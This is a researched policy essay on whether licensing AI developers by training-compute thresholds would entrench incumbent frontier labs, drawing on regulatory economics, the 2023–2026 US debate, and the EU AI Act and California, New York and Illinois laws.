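# Whether compute-threshold licensing would entrench incumbent frontier AI developers

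## Compute thresholds, licenses and what entrenchment means

Compute-threshold licensing is a proposed form of AI regulation that would require developers to get permission from a public authority before training or releasing a model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Several governments already impose lighter duties, such as reporting, on developers of large training runs. Critics, many of them advocates of open-source or decentralized AI, argue that such rules protect the companies already at the frontier. Defenders answer that only a handful of firms train at that scale and that the threshold exempts everyone else. The dispute is hard to judge until its main terms are defined more precisely, starting with the quantity that the threshold measures.

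### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with decimal points. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, one chip would take about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) required developers to report. Forty thousand chips would take about three months.

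Laws differ on which compute counts toward the total. A recital of the EU AI Act includes the main "pre-training" run, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In the cases they knew of, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and many downstream developers fine-tune the same model, which would make a running total tedious to keep. A cumulative count also raises the question of who is responsible for the total when one company modifies another's model.

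Lawmakers could have chosen triggers other than compute. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) sort the options into properties of the developer, such as headcount; the cost of development; properties of the model, such as test results; and impact, such as the number of users. They advise against headcount and other measures of company size, because a small firm like the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be trying AI out. Test results exist only after training, and user numbers only after release, but developers have to estimate compute before training to budget for chips. If a rule governs how a company secures a model during training, the company has to know in advance that the rule applies.

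Compute also tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws, and lower error tends to bring better performance on practical tasks. The relation holds on average and for a given training method, so a developer that cuts its compute to escape a rule, without improving its method, should expect a weaker model.

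The third attraction is that few organizations hold much compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and that a small number of companies dominate their design and manufacture. Data and algorithms are far easier to copy. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, finds that historically, the median year saw three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects a low burden on industry partly because only a few companies can attempt frontier runs, and then only once or twice a year. Critics worry about the same concentration, because a rule that binds a few firms at the top of an industry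 also binds anyone who tries to join them.

Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, and for a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million, excluding staff and experiments. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. If that trend continues, a fixed threshold will reach developers with half the budget after two years and a quarter of it after four.

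The trigger's main weakness is that compute is an indirect measure of risk. Compute loosely predicts a model's error, error loosely predicts capability, and capability loosely predicts risk. Heim and Koessler, who favor compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Risk also depends on how widely a developer distributes a model, what safeguards surround it and who wants to misuse it, none of which a FLOP count measures. Algorithms also improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces more capable models.

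Developers can also work around a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below one: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference, when the finished model answers users. None of the thresholds it surveys counts inference compute. Verification is also weak. Heim and Koessler argue that cloud providers could confirm a developer's figures without seeing its secrets, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators still rely on self-reporting by developers.

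Bommasani and colleagues conclude from such defects that compute should serve, if at all, as an easy first screen, and Heim and Koessler agree that closer tests should decide what a developer must do. A licensing law could therefore use compute to decide who must apply and evaluations of the model to decide who gets permission. A law that treated the FLOP count as proof of danger would base its strictest requirement on its crudest measure. Critics of thresholds seldom mention that the workarounds also affect competition, since a follower that gets close to the frontier by fine-tuning or heavy inference may never come under the rule.

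### From registration to license

A compute threshold only determines which developers have duties. These duties range from filling in a form to waiting for permission, and their effects on competition may differ.

Registration is the lightest requirement. A developer files some facts about itself and its model with a government office and carries on. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) likens it to checking a box that tells the government who is doing what, so that it can respond if something goes wrong. US law, for example, requires anyone who agrees to act for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department within ten days.

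A reporting duty goes further, requiring the developer to publish or submit information such as a safety plan, test results or notices of serious incidents, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Much of the enacted law takes this form. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU AI Act combines reporting with duties to evaluate a model and reduce its risks.

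In an outside audit, an independent party checks the developer's claims. The developer has to find a competent auditor, pay for the audit, and give the auditor access to its systems. Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI auditing industry was still at an early stage.

Some regimes would add a power to block a release, under which the developer may go ahead unless the authority steps in. A license reverses the default, so that training or release is unlawful until the authority agrees. If an understaffed regulator does nothing, a model still comes out on schedule under a blocking power, but under licensing it is held up and the developer bears the cost of the wait.

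A license can also be required at different stages. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers license requirements for training a model, releasing its weights (the trained parameters, which anyone could then download and run) and providing access through an API, which lets customers use the model remotely on the developer's own servers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, separates a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one. It argues for the development license because thieves could steal a model before release, and because internal use and small trials already blur the line between development and deployment. To get a development license, a developer might have to show adequate security against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

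Licenses tend to include the lighter duties as conditions. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 made a license conditional on risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and gave the regulator authority to audit applicants. An entrant facing such a license would have to pay for the paperwork and also wait for the decision.

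People often confuse the categories in public debate, partly because they overlap in practice. US pesticide makers "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before accepting a registration, so registration is in effect a license. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure rule with extraordinary costs can work as a licensing scheme or even a ban, because few could afford to comply.

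In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a process for testing frontier models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Yet within weeks the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the program was in effect an involuntary license. Its evidence was that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable and that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the other side of American politics, reached a similar verdict in August. In October,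 Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework, so even which models it covers remained unclear. The order's trigger is a classified benchmark of hacking ability, not training compute. A government can therefore adopt compute thresholds and something like licensing independently of each other.

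Whether the duties differ in their effect on competition is disputed. Guha and colleagues expect licensing to harm competition and openness more than disclosure or registration would. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, cautions that many of the concerns apply to the lighter duties too. Neither is based on data about AI licensing. But the mechanisms plainly differ. A reporting duty takes staff time, whereas a license also delays a developer's release and subjects it to an official's judgment. A licensing office could therefore show favoritism even if a safety plan takes little work to write, and evidence that licenses shut out small firms in another industry does not show that a duty to report incidents would do the same.

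The threshold can also vary with the duty it triggers. Heim and Koessler say that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, other things being equal. Some drafters of international agreements follow that logic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three proposals that set one threshold for licensing or monitoring and another for outright prohibition, and in each the ban begins at a hundred times as much compute.

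### What counts as entrenchment

An incumbent is a company that already trains and sells models at the frontier. An entrant is a developer trying to get there, whether a startup, a nonprofit, a foreign lab or a group whose members train a model together over the internet. Entrenchment means a lasting increase in incumbents' advantage over entrants, compared with what would have happened without the licensing rule.

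The comparison in that definition is hard to make. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the cost of staying at the frontier has risen with it. If the number of frontier developers fell after a government passed a licensing law, either the law or the rising cost could be the cause. Incumbents could also lose ground after a law that helped them, if they would have lost more without it. A before-and-after comparison therefore reveals little about a law's effect without an estimate of how the industry would have changed anyway.

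A compute-threshold rule entrenches incumbents only if it gives them a lasting competitive advantage. A rule that costs a startup proportionally more than a large developer may be unfair, but it doesn't entrench the large developer if the startup's plans stay the same. A few months of confusion while companies learn the forms would not count either. Whether a rule is worth having is a separate question, since one that entrenches incumbents might still prevent enough harm to justify it.

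One way to look for entrenchment is to count independent frontier developers. The count needs a definition of the frontier that moves with the technology, such as Epoch AI's line at a tenth of the largest run's compute. The number of developers above a fixed figure like 10^26 FLOP will rise as chips get cheaper, even if the leaders are extending their lead. The count also needs a test of independence, so that firms fine-tuning another company's model are not counted as separate frontier developers.

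Another measure is the lag, meaning the time followers take to match what leaders could already do. An October 2026 entry listed on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. A rule affects the lag sooner than it affects the number of developers, since a struggling developer falls behind before it gives up. But the lag depends on which ability one tests. It can also shrink without healthy entry if a license delays the leaders' releases and gives followers time to catch up.

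The third measure is incumbents' share of the market, which comes closest to what economists usually mean by concentration. Sales figures for AI companies are patchy, but shares of computing capacity can serve as a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use.

### Three example developers

The worked examples in later sections use three invented developers. Developer A is an incumbent. Developer B is a challenger with investors and a small business. Developer C is a distributed group that trains on machines with many owners in many places and releases its models as open weights. All three train above 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would apply equally to all three.

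| Over 36 months | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 billion | $200 million | $5 million |
| AI spending | $60 billion | $2 billion | $300 million |
| Share of spending that revenue covers | 67% | 10% | under 2% |

C's budget is small but realistic, since the chip time for one 10^26 run would take a little under a quarter of it at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. A spends 30 times as much as B and 200 times as much as C, so a compliance cost that does not grow with the developer's size takes up a share of C's budget 200 times as large as its share of A's.

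The three developers also show how measures of entrenchment can give different results. If a rule makes C give up, the count of frontier developers falls from three to two, but A's share of the three developers' combined revenue rises only from 99.49 to 99.50 percent. If C stays and a licensing office takes three months longer over B's applications than over A's, the count does not change and revenue may hardly move at first, but B's models reach customers up to three months later relative to A's. Even if A eventually took half of B's sales, its share would rise only to about 99.7 percent. Because A already has nearly all the revenue, revenue share barely changes when an entrant leaves, so the count and the lag are better for detecting early damage.

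## The claim that licensing protects incumbents

Critics of AI licensing say that it would give the leading developers a regulatory moat, an advantage created by law, even if everyone involved acted honestly. Only a few developers are in a position to challenge the leaders, and licensing would add an application process, costs and delays. These burdens would be lightest for the leaders, who already employ safety researchers, lawyers and lobbyists. Officials with little technical knowledge would ask the leaders what the license conditions should be. Once the system existed, license holders would have a reason to defend it.

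Economists worked out most of this reasoning decades before anyone trained a large language model.

### Why a firm might want regulation

The best-known version of this claim comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler asked why politically powerful industries so often seek rules instead of cash from the state. His answer was that a subsidy attracts new firms, which claim a share until little remains for the firms that won it, while a rule can keep new firms out. He therefore predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and that regulators would often slow the growth of young firms as well. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes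 and had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

A license to train AI models is a control on entry in Stigler's sense because an authority can refuse to grant it. His theory therefore applies much more to licensing proposals than to the reporting laws that some states have passed, since a duty to publish a safety plan does not control entry.

Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day and the largest got 3.8 percent. Exemptions for small AI developers fit the same pattern. A ProMarket critique argues that Stigler "overclaims" in his most famous line, though it defends his main contribution. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George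 J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture", for a regulator that comes to serve the firms it regulates, is not Stigler's.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms, because they can bear its costs more easily. This view suits the AI debate better than Stigler's, since a critic who adopts it doesn't have to show that the safety case for licensing is a pretext.

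Stigler explained why firms want protection from entry. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a firm can profit from a burden that falls on itself as well. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, it profits when

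ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s))

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's cost of producing one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and ε_s measure how strongly customers' demand and the fringe's supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market, demand has an elasticity of 1 and the fringe's supply has an elasticity of 2, the right-hand side is one half. A rule that adds a dollar to the fringe's cost per unit then pays off for the dominant firm if it adds less than 50 cents to its own.

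If the three invented developers were the whole industry, A would have about 99.5 percent of revenue, and the right-hand side of the same formula would fall to about one cent on the dollar. A would gain almost nothing today from raising B's and C's costs, because they sell so little that making them sell less would hardly move the price.

Licensing could protect A from the competitor B might become. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough increase in average costs can push small firms out of an industry and deter others from entering. A fixed compliance cost, one that doesn't grow with the developer's size, affects competition only in this way, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. If licensing entrenches AI incumbents, the early signs should therefore be challengers giving up or never starting, with higher prices coming later, if at all.

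Salop and Scheffman add that a mandatory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. This could happen if a law required the safety tests that the leaders already run. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. A rule requiring tests like those would have cost it little extra, while a new developer would have had to build a testing process from scratch.

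The third idea explains how such rules pass. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Bruce Yandle noticed that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would get rid of costly ones. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. The sincere group gives politicians a public reason to act and the self-interested group gains from the result, even if the two never meet.

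Yandle also thought that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. A single FLOP threshold is a very simple rule. He expected such rules to be hard to repeal because the political bargains behind them are hard to reach, and this difficulty would turn a temporary advantage into entrenchment. But he acknowledged that new technology can undo the arrangement and leave incumbents constrained by the rules that once protected them, and gave AT&T's telephone monopoly as one example.

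### From Altman's testimony to the moat argument

In US Senate testimony on May 16, 2023, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define its scope, Altman answered that the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, was by the amount of compute that went into a model. He said the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs, but he thought that would be harder.

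Altman tried to answer in advance the objection that licensing protects incumbents. He said that new rules should not slow down startups, researchers or open-source projects, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He warned against burdens that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the license for much more powerful future systems because the models of 2023 did not need one.

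The warning about capture came up in the same hearing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also favored approval before release, said that a badly designed agency might achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal predicted that the companies' scientists would outmaneuver an agency with too little money or expertise.

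Blumenthal and Marcus have different fears about the same agency. Blumenthal fears a regulator too weak to stop incumbents from doing as they like. Marcus fears rules that are strict enough to stop small developers but lack the substance to restrain large ones. Both could happen at once, but only the second would give incumbents a lasting advantage over entrants.

A few weeks later the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a reply, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, in AI as Normal Technology. They argued first that enforcement would fail, because training gets cheaper so quickly that a government would need ever more intrusive surveillance of data centers to find violators. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, then one of the best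 open language models, was trained on 384 chips over two months, at a cost they estimated to be under $1 million. They thought licensing could gain a few years at most.

Second, they argued that a license would concentrate the industry, which creates its own risks. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same system, one person may get the same rejection everywhere. A handful of companies would also decide what chatbots may say to millions of people. Those companies would gain even more influence in policy debates, where they could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

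The Falcon example is weaker evidence against a high threshold than against licensing in general. At the chip speed given earlier, 384 chips running for 60 days perform at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/150 of 10^26. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that a license for only the largest runs might be more feasible, though they still thought it would require extraordinary state powers. Their two points are also in tension, because if evasion is easy, a license protects incumbents mainly from rivals who obey the law. That group may be large, since investors and business customers are unlikely to fund or buy from a developer that trains illegally.

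Others made the argument more bluntly that year. In his June essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms to describe AI executives who wanted licensing as bootleggers hoping for a government-approved cartel. In July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to the early licensing proposal *Frontier AI Regulation* with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which argued that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power in the companies with full access to the strongest models. In October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, said that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.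 Ng and LeCun both signed Mozilla's October 31 joint statement on AI safety and openness, which warned that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power and hurt competition.

The argument came up in the 2024 legislative debate over California's SB 1047. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes a bill that required safety testing, mainly for models costing more than $100 million to develop. The bill did not require a license, and hardly any startup could have spent enough to fall under it. Startup founders, investors and open-source developers opposed it anyway. Many startups build on open-weight models that larger companies such as Meta give away. Opponents argued that if a law made those companies liable for what strangers did with modified copies, they might stop releasing the models, and the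 startups would have to rent a closed model from an incumbent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, which conflicts with the idea that incumbents always want regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist turned White House AI adviser, has since become the most prominent person to make the charge. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and accused it of causing a wave of state rules that hurt startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

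In July 2026 Sacks returned to the subject on a podcast. According to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he objected to calls to treat Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property. American companies such as the coding startup Cursor had built on one of these models, Kimi K2.5, and he said that stigmatizing such work would wreck the American open-source community. In August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compared Amodei's position to wanting a DMV, the state office that issues driver's licenses. He said Anthropic wanted strict rules that only it could easily meet. Anthropic disputed his account of what Amodei had said.

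Sacks made the same accusation against three different policies, so evidence for it in one case doesn't apply to the others. The 2025 state rules mostly imposed reporting duties, and a stigma on Chinese models has nothing to do with training compute. Only the August complaint concerned anything like a license.

By November 2026 the suspicion had spread beyond Sacks's circle. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observed that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were reducing their commercial lead. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* blames lawmakers' lack of expertise, which leads them to turn to the companies they mean to regulate and end up with "guardrails that double as moats".

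### The decentralized-AI version

Supporters of decentralized AI want people to train and run models on machines with many owners. They share the worry about market power, but their deeper objection is political. Compute is attractive to regulators because chips are countable and have few owners. Decentralists think these same traits create a single point of control, and that a state or a few firms holding it can decide who gets to build advanced AI.

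A compute threshold would strengthen government control over AI development step by step. To enforce it, an authority has to know who is running very large computing jobs, so it needs reports from cloud companies, chip sellers or the chips themselves. A later government could lower the threshold, change which operations count, or refuse licenses to groups it dislikes, and use the same reports to enforce those decisions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues for governing compute, lists the centralization of power among the risks of doing it badly.

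Companies in this movement present their own work as the remedy. Prime Intellect, a startup that trains models on machines in several countries, launched its first such run in October 2024 with the stated aim of preventing a few central organizations from controlling advanced AI. Nous Research, which is building a network for the same purpose, makes a similar argument. Open-source advocates make a related argument about users. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses must rent their tools from a few companies and can't inspect or change them.

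This objection would apply even if licensing had no effect on competition. An office that approved every applicant would still create the checkpoint, while leaving the number of frontier developers unchanged. Conversely, a regime could favor incumbents through paperwork alone, without monitoring any chips.

Supporters of licensing can answer that the single point of control already exists, because a government can pressure a few large companies whatever the statute says. The Trump administration needed no compute threshold to pressure Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Decentralists think the same events show why people need models that no single company can withdraw, and that a license would extend the government's reach to the groups trying to build them.

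### What supporters answer

The usual reply is that a high threshold leaves small developers alone, a point Altman made to the Senate from the start. Amodei makes the same case for newer laws. According to Lawfare, he says Anthropic has tried to limit collateral damage and points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose burdens depend on whether a developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue. He told KQED, in *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Startups dispute how much such thresholds protect them.

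A second reply is that cost already concentrates the industry. Altman told Senator Cory Booker that few companies would be able to train true frontier models "just because of the resources required". He expected wide access to come from other businesses building products on those models. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* partly concedes the point, accepting that only a few well-funded firms may be able to keep up if progress depends on scale. High costs limit how much harm a license could do to competition, but they don't rule it out. Losing one developer matters more when only five or six can compete than it would in an industry of hundreds.

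Altman went further in the same exchange, saying that having few frontier developers brings benefits as well as dangers, because there are fewer companies to watch. Supporters who agree with him differ from the critics more over values than over facts. If a license makes AI safer partly by keeping the number of frontier developers small, no redesign could prevent entrenchment without losing some of the safety benefit. Supporters who expect the benefit to come from tests and security don't face this tradeoff, because more developers could pass the same tests.

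The reply to the charge of self-interest is that an incumbent's reasons for supporting a rule don't settle whether the rule is good. In Yandle's story, the Baptists may have been right about alcohol even though the bootleggers profited. Some backers of SB 1047, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ran no frontier company. The opponents had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, Ng runs a fund that does the same, and LeCun's employer gave its models away to compete with companies that sold theirs. Amodei's answer to Sacks, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), also appeals to motive by stressing how much he and Vice President JD Vance agree about spreading AI's benefits.

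A company's support for a rule is still some evidence that it expects to gain, or at least to lose little, because it knows its own costs better than any senator does. But this evidence is weak, since the company might also back the rule out of honest concern, to avoid something stricter, or because it prefers one national law to many state ones. The testimony would be the same in each case, so more testimony won't distinguish these motives, but evidence about how a given rule affects challengers can.

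### Four ways a license could favor incumbents

The word "moat" covers at least four mechanisms, and a rule could work through one of them and not the others.

Whether licensing protects incumbents depends largely on where the threshold falls. If only the leaders are above it, they carry the whole burden and challengers may even gain slightly. Licensing is more likely to entrench the leaders if the threshold falls among the challengers, or if cheaper chips later bring challengers up to it. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* calls the result a "regulatory cliff", because a developer that crosses the threshold takes on all the duties at once and may decide to stay just below it. Researchers can check for this by counting the developers on each side of a threshold and projecting the count forward. Conditions other than compute also matter. A 10^26 FLOP rule that applied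 only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue would cover A but not B or C.

The effect of a compliance cost depends on its size as well as on how unevenly it falls. A fixed cost of $3 million would take 1 percent of C's budget, and C would probably train its model anyway. A cost of $60 million would take a fifth of C's budget, and C might drop the project, while A would spend only a tenth of a percent of its own. Critics who cite only the 200-fold gap between C's burden and A's have not shown that anyone would leave the market. To show that, they need to estimate the cost in dollars and compare it with the budgets of real entrants.

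Some duties are hard for open developers to meet however much they spend. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies, and a distributed group may have no one who could sign on behalf of all its members. A duty that C could meet by spending more is an ordinary compliance cost, but one that it couldn't meet even with A's budget is in effect a ban on C's way of releasing models.

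Official discretion matters only where an authority can refuse or delay a license. This part of the argument is closest to Stigler's. An office might take longer over unfamiliar applicants, write its tests around the methods of the companies it knows best, or hire staff from those companies who later return to them. These effects would appear in approval times and refusal rates for new and established applicants, not in estimates of compliance costs. No AI licensing office has yet produced figures on approval times or refusal rates.

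## Whom current rules and proposals cover

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to hold a license because of its training compute. The laws in force mostly require disclosure. The main bill in Congress, the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license auditors who inspect AI developers, not the developers themselves. Other proposals would make developers wait for permission, but none has become law.

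### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has the lowest of the major thresholds. It presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the usual American figure.

A developer must notify the European Commission, which works through its AI Office, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model should be exempt, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also apply the duties to a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users, and it presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use the model. The developer can ask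 for a reassessment six months after this decision.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties do not depend on the developer's revenue.

Developers below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold also have duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, and most must also write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.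 The 10^25 threshold therefore exempts smaller developers only from the additional duties that apply above it.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the closest any law in force comes to a power to block models, but developers don't need approval before release.

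### The 2023 executive order and SB 1047

The American figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training models above that level had to tell the federal government about their plans, how they protected the trained weights and how the models performed in adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also covered owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than twelve days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

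California's SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and that compute cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price for compute, a developer could have trained with up to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied. That level would have risen as chips got cheaper. A separate clause would have covered developers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

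A covered developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself, and the state could have sued afterwards. When a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. In his September 2024 veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

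### Three state laws with the same thresholds

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the shutdown requirement and the duty of care. The law took effect in January 2026 and defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

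Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, include their assessments of catastrophic risk in their model reports, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

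The California attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, but the law sets no fine for violating them.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. The amended act uses the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers will also have to file ownership information with a new state office and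 help pay for it. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its definitions and thresholds closely track those of California and New York. The main difference is that developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a first for a state law. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), this requirement applies to large frontier developers, which must also publish audit results and address the risks of internal use.

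Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the state attorney general can pursue them. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and audits start a year later. As of December 2026, only California's law among the three is in force, and no developer has yet had to undergo an audit under a state frontier-AI law.

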